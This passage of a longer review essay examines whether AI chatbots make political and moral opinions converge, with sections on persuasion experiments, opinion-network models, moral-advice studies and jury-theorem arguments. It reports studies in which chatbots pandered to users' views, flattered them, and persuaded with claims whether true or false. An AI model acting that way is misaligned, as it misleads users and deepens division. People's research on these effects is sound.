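The largest experiments had models openly argue for a position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive model without special training, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points out of 100. For the two models tested both ways, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word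 message. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of newer models with that of people, including professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. In the conversations they could follow up, AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points and human persuaders by 7.3. When participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

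A single conversation therefore has little effect after several months. But people who use chatbots every week may talk about politics many times a year, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. Repeated conversations might also stop persuading people once they had heard the main arguments.

The 2026 experiments also offer some evidence on whether AI draws people towards the same point or moves everyone equally. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the position at the start, but only 3.7 among those fairly favourable to it. After talking to AI, 48% of those who had opposed the position supported it. If AI moves opponents more than supporters, its persuasion will narrow the spread of opinion. However, part of the difference may be because supporters had less room to move, and the advantages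 are measured against human persuaders rather than no persuasion.

All of these models were instructed to persuade, and everyone who discussed a given issue in the 2026 experiments heard a case for the same side. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, and users can ask them for the opposing case. The experiments are good evidence of how AI could change opinions if someone used it for that purpose, but weaker evidence of its current effect.

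### Three rival predictions

Sourati and colleagues expect people to converge on the outlook most common in the models' training data, which is that of Western, educated and well-off people. If they are right, opinions should move towards the models' positions, and people who start furthest away, many of them outside the West, should move most.

Coeckelbergh warns of nearly the reverse in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025). He fears that AI could help create epistemic bubbles, in which people hear only the beliefs of their own group, and that people inside them may come to think either that their group has the only truth or that every group has its own. The second belief is a form of relativism, and it gives people little reason to revise their views, since no one outside the group could show them to be wrong.

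How much this would harm democracy depends on what democracy requires. Coeckelbergh contrasts Joseph Schumpeter's minimal account, in which citizens only choose between competing elites, with deliberative theories such as Jürgen Habermas's, in which citizens reason together in public. People in separate bubbles could still vote, but they could hardly reason together if they never heard each other's arguments.

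The philosopher Dan Williams predicts that political views will converge and thinks this could be an improvement. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his view that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models are a "technocratising force" that moves it back. As Hvylya summarizes his essay, developers build chatbots to be accurate and useful, while social media rewards whatever holds people's attention. A chatbot can also patiently take one person through the evidence and answer their doubts, which a newspaper can't do. Williams calls his thesis highly speculative and says it rests mainly on his own use of the models. He also accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that losing diversity could be dangerous.

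The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* makes a related case based on the industry's structure. A handful of companies train the leading models on overlapping data, and ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. The author answers the objection that a chatbot will argue for any side on request with a comparison to printing presses, where a few institutions controlled what was printed even though the books conflicted. That is a fair point about who has power over the models, but people's opinions will still diverge if they ask for opposite arguments and believe them.

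Burn-Murdoch found that all the chatbots he tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions, which supports Williams. *AI Pandering*, however, supports Coeckelbergh. In that study, language models posed as users with various political views and talked to chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

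Both findings can be true. Suppose a user's view is at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a chatbot starts at 50 and drifts to 70 as they talk. The chatbot has pandered to her, but it is still more moderate than she is and may draw her towards the middle. Some of the chatbots in *AI Pandering* also encouraged users to act on their views. Neither study measured whether a human user changed her mind.

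Experiments with people suggest that chatbots can bring political camps a little closer. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a single conversation with a chatbot that didn't fit people's expectations of a political group reduced polarization, but the effect didn't last. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side while the AI supplied counterarguments softened towards their opponents immediately. Those who had to argue against their own side may have softened more slowly but for longer, though this evidence is exploratory. However, people can come to think better of their opponents without agreeing with them.

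### When convergence is a gain

Williams's argument is most convincing for beliefs that are plainly false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. If people who think the moon landings were fake change their minds after seeing good evidence, their beliefs become more accurate as well as more like everyone else's, but a measure of diversity would not show the gain in accuracy.

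But Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their conversation partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

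So someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot now has a truer belief, but she might not have noticed if the chatbot had been wrong. By the four questions about delegated beliefs, she has done no better than Mira, who believed a chatbot that happened to be right about laetrile. Whether this kind of persuasion leaves a society better informed will depend mostly on the companies that build and deploy the models.

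Many political questions also have no expert answer to converge on. Engineers can estimate how often nuclear power stations fail, but how much risk is worth accepting depends partly on what people value. A model that gives a single answer to both kinds of question could produce what *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) calls a consensus illusion, where a narrow view looks like broad agreement. Convergence can also spread errors, as it did with American television in the 1960s. Most people watched the same three evening news programmes, which relied heavily on officials and credentialed experts, so viewers came to share those officials' mistakes.

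In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a benchmark for distinguishing beneficial from harmful influence on users' views. Some standard of this kind is necessary because knowing that people moved towards a model's position doesn't tell us whether they had good reason to.

### What personalization changes

Across the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that giving models information about a person's attitudes and background made them only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one. The models in those experiments adapted their arguments to the person but kept the same conclusion. Williams likewise expects conversations to be fitted to each person while leading everyone to the same view. Bubbles form when the conclusion itself changes to suit the user, as it did in *AI Pandering*, so the small effect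 of personal information in these experiments is not evidence against them.

Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model of a social network helps to show how much this matters. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, the new opinion is an average of the one they started with, which has weight λ, and the opinions they find in other people's posts, which have weight 1 − λ. An AI system edits the posts first. In the simplest version, it turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, which lies part of the way from *x* to a fixed point ν. If everyone in a group listens equally to the whole group and to nobody else, its average opinion settles at

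x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

where x₀ is the average at the start.

Suppose a town has two camps with average opinions of 0.3 and 0.7, and people listen only to their own camp. Let λ be 0.2 and *m* be 0.9, so the AI moves each post a tenth of the way to ν. Without the AI, the gap between the camps would stay at 0.4.

| | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
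| Same AI for both, ν = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Personalized AI, ν = 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

A shared AI narrows the gap between the camps by more than a quarter, while one that favours each camp's own side widens it by about the same proportion, even though the edits are equally strong in both cases. The shared AI at first moves the first camp's posts by only 0.05, but the camp's average opinion eventually rises by 0.14 because people keep reading and responding to edited posts. Opinions within each camp stay exactly as varied as they would have been without the AI, since everyone in a camp hears the same average.

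Real networks are more complicated, and these values are only an illustration. But *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulated group discussions, found broadly similar results. The AI had the most influence when it was personalized to the user's profile. A neutral AI weakened echo chambers by moving like-minded groups back towards the middle.

### What a survey would have to measure

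The experiments with people measure changes in individuals, and the work on networks relies on simulation. To find out whether AI is making a real population's views converge, researchers would have to survey it repeatedly and separate AI's effect from that of a war, an election or a change in which news people follow. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't wouldn't isolate AI's effect, because the two groups probably already differed in age, education and politics.

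A better design would first record the main models' positions on many issues, then track the same people's opinions for several years. If AI is causing convergence, opinions should move towards the models' positions, and move more on issues where the models lean strongly than on issues where they are balanced. The study of online mathematics similarly compared problems that students could paste into a chatbot with problems they couldn't.

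Researchers could also give randomly chosen people free access to one of several chatbots. If Grok and GPT lean in different political directions, their users' views should diverge, while the views of people using the same chatbot should become more alike. Assigning chatbots to whole towns instead of individuals would help, since people who don't use AI still talk to those who do.

The survey would need to report the average view, the spread of views within political groups and the gap between those groups. It should also look at how people combine views on different issues. Research on voters has found that fewer than 20% hold ideologically consistent opinions. Someone might favour both gun control and the death penalty, for example. If people began to take all their opinions from the same model, one of a person's views might be enough to predict the rest, even if the spread on each issue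 hadn't changed. Asking people what they think others believe would help to detect a consensus illusion.

Such a study would need about 3,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 5% difference in standard deviation between them, assuming that opinions roughly follow a bell curve. Researchers would also need to interview at least some participants in person, because people who paste survey questions into a chatbot would make the population look more uniform than it is.

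## Testing whether shared moral values are being lost

The moral part of step 4 seems to contradict the rest, since people who grow more alike should share more values, not fewer. Sourati and colleagues don't argue separately that societies are losing their shared values, so we first need to define what would count as such a loss.

### Three ways to lose a shared value

Suppose nearly everyone in a town believes that adult children should look after their ageing parents. The residents start asking chatbots for advice about their parents. Ten years later, a visitor concludes that the town has lost this value, which could mean any of three things.

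One is replacement, in which the town swaps one shared value for another. The chatbots put more weight on people's freedom to live their own lives, and most residents have come to do the same.

She might instead have found fragmentation, with residents no longer agreeing about what children owe their parents because the chatbots adapt to each user. The chatbots tell a woman who is tired of caring for her mother that she has done enough, but tell her brother that she should do more.

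Alternatively, people may still share a value but no longer discuss its limits or know the reasons for it. For example, everyone may still believe that children should look after their parents, but take the hard cases to a chatbot instead of to relatives, neighbours or a priest. They have then never argued with one another about whether the duty extends to a father who was violent, and they can only repeat the duty when a newcomer asks why it exists.

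| Reading | What would support it | What a survey of values would show |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Values move towards those the models express, especially among heavy users | The average moves, and different societies become more alike |
| Fragmentation | People who ask the same moral question get different answers and adopt them | The spread of values grows |
| Hollowing out | People discuss moral questions with one another less and defend their views less well | Possibly nothing |

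Fragmentation means that people no longer share values, and hollowing out means that they can no longer justify their values to one another. Replacement can happen without either, as when a town's residents debate family duty and come to share a new view of it. Replacement is therefore a loss only if the old values were better or the residents had little part in choosing the new ones.

### The arguments that a loss is under way

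Delacroix's account of how moral views form, in *Designing with Uncertainty*, fits the hollowing-out reading. People often start with a vague unease and need somewhere to talk it through before they have to defend a position in public. A woman who feels bad about moving her father into a care home might mention it to a friend at church, and realize as they talk that she is troubled by a promise she once made to him. Delacroix calls such settings "transitional conversational spaces" and says that religious communities, civic associations and trade unions used to provide them.

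Delacroix blames the erosion of these spaces on digital platforms, especially social media, which reward certainty and punish nuance. She doesn't blame language models, and she thinks specially designed ones could help rebuild the spaces. She argues her case without measuring how often people have such conversations. Her account also makes the effect of AI harder to test, because a decline in moral conversation could have begun well before chatbots.

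In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, a 2026 workshop paper, Dogkas argues that language models cause people who reason with them to lose some of the concepts they need to make sense of their lives. The argument draws on expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts. On this account, a model expresses attitudes mechanically. When it calls something unjust, it expresses a statistical average of the attitudes in its training data, and it filters out unusual moral perspectives as noise.

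This last idea comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose best-known example is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women who were sexually harassed had trouble explaining what was wrong. The example partly counts against Dogkas, because a woman who described such treatment to a chatbot today would probably learn the term. Models are good at passing on concepts that someone has already written about. But women developed this concept in the 1970s by comparing their experiences with one another, and if people discuss such experiences only with a chatbot, they may be slower to notice what they have in common.

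He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a more general influence in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*. They argue that AI affects collective morality because it produces, passes on and receives information. They think hidden influences in model development could become dangerous once social dynamics amplify them, though early intervention might reverse the damage. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adds that reliance on similar models could make people more alike in how they justify their beliefs, as well as in what they believe. The residents could then still give the newcomer reasons, but all of them would give the same reasons.

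These are all arguments about what could happen. The evidence comes from tests of the values models express and experiments on whether people adopt those values.

### The values that models express

In the tests that Sourati and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5's answers to the World Values Survey and a moral questionnaire varied much less than people's. This is less surprising than it sounds, because asking one model a thousand times is more like asking one person a thousand times than surveying a thousand people. The uniformity still matters for the replacement reading, because millions of people consult the same model.

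Later studies had models play many different people, a method called silicon sampling. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that the simulated people varied less than real respondents to the World Values Survey on all 27 questions. On seven questions about ethical norms they didn't vary at all, partly because the models tended to give a single answer about serious wrongdoing. Real surveys usually find a few people who think a serious wrong can be justified, and it isn't obvious that a society needs people to hold that view.

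Philosophers are a harder test because they disagree on many questions and have thought about why. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers and had them answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The models' answers varied less than the philosophers' own. With answers scored from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance per question was 0.062 for the philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. The models also exaggerated the differences between specialisms. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, this gap averaged 69 points.

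Part of this follows from the method. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives the answer it rates most likely. If 60% of the specialists and 34% of the other philosophers held the Aristotelian view, a model whose probabilities matched these figures would attribute the view to every specialist and to none of the others. The gap between the groups would grow from 26 points to 100, and all disagreement within each group would vanish, even though the model's probabilities were correct. In addition, 81% of the answers in the human data are missing.

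Even so, someone who asks a chatbot what Aristotelians think will also tend to get one likely answer, and may never find out how much Aristotelians disagree. The models did worst on the philosophy of religion, and capital punishment was among the five questions they predicted least well. Training one model on earlier survey answers made its answers to different questions fit together better, but it then predicted the same answer for every philosopher on 15 of the questions.

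According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, Daryani and colleagues reviewed research on cultural homogenization and found that models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. For the replacement reading to be true, the town's values would have to shift in the same direction. However, Sourati co-authored the review and Dehghani supervised it, so it doesn't provide independent support for their article.

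None of this research measured whether users' values changed. The survey design suited to political views would also work for values, but it would have to account for the trend towards individualism that began in many societies long before chatbots. Respect for parental authority might be a good value to track in a country where it is considered very important.

### Whether people follow moral advice

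Experiments on moral advice come closer to showing an effect on people. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. This was two weeks after its release, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

They then had each American participant read one of these answers before judging a trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge in front of it. The advice shifted judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading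 its argument against. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without any advice.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who barely noticed the advice were probably less affected by it, so the effect across all participants would have been smaller.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a follow-up with 1,269 participants, tested whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. The researchers used the bridge version and removed the argument from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. With the argument, 70% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 27% when ChatGPT advised against it. With only the recommendation, 77% and 23% approved. The results were similar when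 the researchers attributed the advice to an unnamed moral adviser. The researchers suggest that people want a way out of a painful dilemma and that any advice provides one.

These experiments had no group that judged the case without advice, so they can't show how far either answer moved people from their own view. They do show that the same influence could unite or divide people. If everyone read ChatGPT's argument against pushing the stranger, 27% would approve of pushing, and two people chosen at random would agree about 61% of the time. If half read that argument and half read the one in favour, about 49% would approve, and two people would agree only half the time. Replacement is therefore more likely if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, and fragmentation if its answers vary.

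Krügel and colleagues note that newer versions of ChatGPT recognize the trolley problem and don't take a side. Chatbots may still be inconsistent on moral questions that look less like textbook dilemmas, particularly if they flatter people, as Claude sometimes did in conversations Anthropic studied. If the tired daughter and her brother each described their quarrel to a flattering chatbot, both might become more certain they were right. This would be fragmentation on a small scale, but nobody has measured whether such cases add up across a society.

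Advice doesn't always change people's decisions, either. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but some decisions didn't change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

### Advice that seems good enough

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas that someone might realistically ask a chatbot about. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers that he could get $300 online. British participants used a slider to show what he should do, on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

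In the first experiment, with 189 participants, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher with a PhD made no detectable difference, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot about everyday problems, and half of them got absurd replies. The chatbot told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project, to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People who got such replies trusted the chatbot much less, but its later advice about the laptop or a used car influenced them about as much as it influenced the other participants.

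In the third experiment, 663 people read selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as the claim that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. The ridiculous reasons made people about seven points more generous. Advice without reasons, which only restated the dilemma after the recommendation, made them about seven points more selfish. Advice with good reasons did not work significantly better than advice without reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

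This result is good-enough acceptance applied to morals. It is also the closest thing to direct evidence for hollowing out, because someone who adopts a verdict without weighing the reasons for it will have trouble justifying it to anyone else. But the reported averages imply a shift of about ten points with good reasons and seven without any. That difference could be chance, or reasons could have a real effect of a few points that the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

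The reasons for taking the higher price are also obvious. A participant who read only the recommendation could have thought of the extra $100 herself and decided it mattered more than she first assumed. She would then have changed her mind for a reason, even though the chatbot hadn't supplied it. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking participants to defend their answer to the uncle. It would also help to know whether the effect lasts, which Landes and colleagues doubt.

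### Whether moral deference is worse than factual deference

Hardwig argued that it is often rational to believe an expert whose evidence one can't check. Many philosophers think morality is different. Landes and colleagues observe that it seems odd to believe eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so. Critics of moral deference argue that it limits a person's moral growth, makes her beliefs inauthentic and reduces what she can contribute to her community's moral thinking.

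The case for deferring to AI is that it might give better answers. *live by the claude die by the claude*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this view before criticizing it. On this view, an AI can combine more kinds of knowledge than a person can, reason consistently without getting tired, and count everyone's interests equally. The essay replies that Adam Smith, Immanuel Kant and John Rawls also asked people to look beyond their own point of view, but expected each person to do so through her own imagination.

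That difference is real, but it doesn't show that deference is a mistake. If the tired daughter gets a fairer answer from a chatbot than she would have reached alone, her mother is better off, and it would be strange to put the daughter's moral growth ahead of her mother's care.

A better reason for caution is that moral advice is harder to check. Daniel, who asked a chatbot about laetrile, had grounds for trusting it because a pharmacist had compared its answers with her reference books, but no such book covers what children owe their parents. The oncologist could have corrected a wrong answer about laetrile, whereas if the chatbot wrongly tells Daniel that he has done enough for his father, he may never discover the mistake and will probably feel relieved. Moral deference therefore tends to do worse on two of the four questions about delegated beliefs: whether a person has grounds for trusting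 the source and whether she would notice an error.

People may not notice this difference. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* observes that moral advice tends to feel like objective fact rather than opinion, so users may accept a chatbot's judgment about their duties as they would a scientific fact.

Still, moral deference can be reasonable. Claire, who grew up among racists and wants to stop sharing their beliefs, has good evidence that her moral judgement about race is unreliable. Many moral questions also depend partly on facts. Someone deciding whether to eat octopus might sensibly defer on whether octopuses feel pain and then decide for herself whether eating them is wrong.

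Some decisions may need a person even when the AI's answer is right. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. This applies more to judges and doctors than to people asking for advice, but a milder version may apply within families. A mother might reasonably want her daughter, rather than a chatbot, to decide what happens to her.

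### Advisers that ask questions

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of artificial moral adviser, including some that would take over moral decisions completely and others that would ask the user Socratic questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the case for Socratic advisers, which is that moral values depend on context and change with experience, so an adviser should help people examine a dilemma and challenge their own assumptions instead of applying fixed rules for them.

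Such an adviser could ask the tired daughter what she had promised her mother, what her brother would say and whether she would judge a friend in her position as harshly. She would have to do the thinking herself, and would then know why she reached her conclusion. Yang similarly argues in *Against Moral Deference* that artificial moral agents can cultivate practical wisdom rather than erode it.

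The choice of questions matters, though, because asking the daughter what she wants from her own life would lead her to a different conclusion than asking what her mother did for her. A few similar models might ask everyone the same questions. An adviser can also gain authority it hasn't earned. Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people and found that those who considered language models more likeable and intelligent also tended to consider them more capable of moral judgement.

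Some users won't want to be asked questions. If Krügel and colleagues are right that people take advice to escape a dilemma, these users will leave an adviser that keeps them in it for one that gives them an answer.

A questioning adviser might also protect each user's epistemic agency and still leave moral values hollowed out, because the daughter would be working out her view with a machine instead of her brother. Delacroix goes further by proposing interfaces that communities can adjust for themselves and that show answers from several models trained on different data, so that users can see that a value judgement is open to dispute. These interfaces are meant to help people take half-formed views into public discussion, although a private conversation could also replace that discussion.

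### Whether moral disagreement is worth keeping

Not all moral disagreement is valuable. Societies did not become worse off when they came to agree that slavery is wrong, and a model that persuaded the last few defenders of slavery to change their minds would be doing some good.

Delacroix distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which is about how to interpret a situation and can remain when everyone knows the facts. How long the mother is likely to need care is an example of the first kind. As an example of the second, the daughter and her brother may agree about everything she has done and still disagree about whether it was enough. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to questions like this, people may mistake a contestable judgement for a settled one.

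Disagreement is also how societies find out that they are wrong. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority in the countries that practised it. If a chatbot had been trained on the published writing of 1750 and tuned to give answers that most readers of the time approved of, its answers would probably have defended slavery. Today's models may likewise give confident answers that later generations will find appalling, and the first people to see that those answers are wrong will need others willing to hear them out.

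People's ability to object to one another and answer objections seems worth protecting, and hollowing out would destroy it. An experiment could measure this ability, which a survey of opinions can't. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss their personal dilemmas with either a chatbot or friends for several months, then bring them together in small groups, without AI, to discuss a hard case. If the chatbot users held much the same views as the others but were worse at explaining them or responding to criticism, their values would be hollowing out. The case would have to be new to the participants, because someone who had memorized a chatbot's argument about caring for parents could sound thoughtful without being able to say whether it applies to a father who had been violent.

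## Working out whether a less varied group reasons worse

The first half of step 5 is the claim that a society reasons worse after losing variety. Experiments have found that AI makes people's writing and ideas somewhat more alike, but people also become more alike when they all discover the right answer. Several mathematical models of how a group turns its members' judgements into a result can help show when the change does harm, though all of them simplify heavily.

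### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a town council wants to know whether closing the high street to cars would increase local shops' takings. The question has a right answer, although nobody knows it yet. The council asks 101 residents to vote yes or no, and each has a 60% chance of being right.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that a majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. His theorem has two conditions. Each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters must be independent, meaning that learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If *n* voters (an odd number) are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

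P = Σ [n! / h!(n − h)!] × pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n + 1)/2 to n

Each term is the probability that exactly *h* voters are right. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time. Their majority is right 20 times in 27, or about 74% of the time. The majority of the 101 residents is right about 98% of the time, because on average about 61 of them are right and only 51 need to be.

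The theorem also implies that voting makes a group less accurate when its members are usually wrong. If each resident were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Most people's first answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is wrong, so a vote on first answers would be wrong too. A group like that would be more accurate if its members copied a good chatbot.

### Copying one adviser

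If all 101 residents instead ask the same chatbot, which is right about such questions 90% of the time, and vote for its answer, each resident's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, because whenever the chatbot is wrong, everyone is. With a chatbot that was right 99% of the time, the majority would improve slightly. So the majority improves only if the chatbot is more accurate than the majority was without it (98%), not just more accurate than a typical resident (60%).

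The majority vote can become less accurate even if most people keep thinking for themselves. The table shows what happens when some residents copy the 90% chatbot and the rest vote independently.

| Residents who copy | Average accuracy of a resident | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 40 | 72% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

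A few copiers help a little, since they add accurate votes without deciding the outcome. With 40 copiers, the majority is already no more accurate than the chatbot. When the chatbot is wrong, 51 of the other 61 residents would have to be right for the majority to be right, and on average only about 37 are.

As more residents copy, individuals keep getting more accurate while their majority vote gets less accurate. An experiment that scored only individuals would therefore show an improvement, which would be the right conclusion for some purposes. If each resident is asking whether two medicines interact, nobody takes a vote, and being right 90% of the time is better than being right 60% of the time.

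The harm to the majority comes from everyone making the same mistakes. If the residents split evenly among three chatbots that were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. With five such chatbots, it would be right about 99% of the time, even though every resident had stopped thinking about the question. Real models' mistakes probably overlap, so using several would help less than these figures suggest.

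### How independent people were before

The figure of 98% overstates the residents' reliability, because people who have never met can still make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, point out that voters share evidence, language and ways of thinking. A misleading report in the local newspaper would misinform many residents at once. If the shared evidence is misleading on one question in ten, even the majority of an enormous group will be right only about 90% of the time.

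In that town, switching to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would barely reduce the majority's accuracy. How much a society loses therefore depends on how varied its sources were beforehand. Americans who got their news from three similar evening programmes in the 1960s had less independence to lose than people who read many different newspapers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. The privacy could make the problem worse, because someone who hears the same answer from five neighbours may take it as five independent opinions without knowing that they all consulted the same source.

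Following a leader doesn't always destroy independence, though. Estlund gives an example in which a leader is right 80% of the time and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is also right 60% of the time, independently of the other. This is possible because the two voters rarely ignore a correct leader on the same occasion. People who use the same chatbot seem more likely to reject its correct answers on the same occasions, since they will tend to find the same answers convincing.

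The example also can't extend to a large society. In the example, the correlation between the leader being right and a voter being right is about 0.1, and at most 96 voters who are independent of one another can each have that correlation with a single leader. If millions of voters were independent of one another, each could follow the leader only very slightly.

### Diverse problem solvers

In many tasks, such as designing a street layout, people build on one another's ideas instead of voting. The best-known argument for diversity in such work is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and problem solvers search for a point with a high value. Each solver has a list of three different step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries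 each step in turn, moves whenever that leads to a higher value, and stops when none of its steps does. The next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the group continues until no member can improve on the result.

With steps of up to 20, there are 6,840 possible solvers. The ten best, working together, reached an average value of 93.5, while ten chosen at random reached 96.1. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. The random group was more varied, so there were fewer places where every member got stuck.

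However, the solvers barely differed in ability. In one run with steps of up to 12, the best solver averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so the members of a random group were, on average, only slightly less able than the best solvers. The values on the circle are also random, so a solver can't learn anything from one point about its neighbours, as an expert can in most real problems.

Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, if the pool of solvers is big enough, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every solution short of the best, at least one solver can improve on it, and that one solver is better than all the others.

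In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticizes both the theorem and its use. She gives a counterexample in which solvers get stuck because they can only move between equally good solutions. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem but, she argues, leaves it trivial. Suppose there are six solvers. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, whereas the best fifty of 10,000 draws will be fifty copies of the best solver. The theorem then shows only that all six together do better than the best one alone. An employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant, so she concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring.

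Assuming copies is less strange for AI, since millions of people can consult the same model. But the theorem would still compare one solver with a group that contains that solver and all the others, and it would still assume that the group always succeeds. It therefore can't show that a varied group of people would do better than people who share a very good model.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributes the result to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does. *Fatal errors and misuse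 of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used such results to defend democracy.

The observation about getting stuck still holds despite these criticisms. If every resident starts from the same chatbot's ideas for the high street, they may all overlook the same better plan. But we can't learn from the simulation how often that happens, or how much ability is worth giving up to avoid it.

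### One algorithm for every employer

A shared source can also do harm when the people using it aren't working together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

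If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the list. If the second firm has its own ranking, it gets its first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. The first name on a separate ranking is often a better choice than the second name on the algorithm's, because an applicant whom the algorithm underrated gets another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

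In one example with three applicants, when firms share an algorithm, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another example, with three firms, the results are nearly the same, 0.551 against 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, using it is better for everyone. In one standard model of ranking errors, a shared list does no harm.

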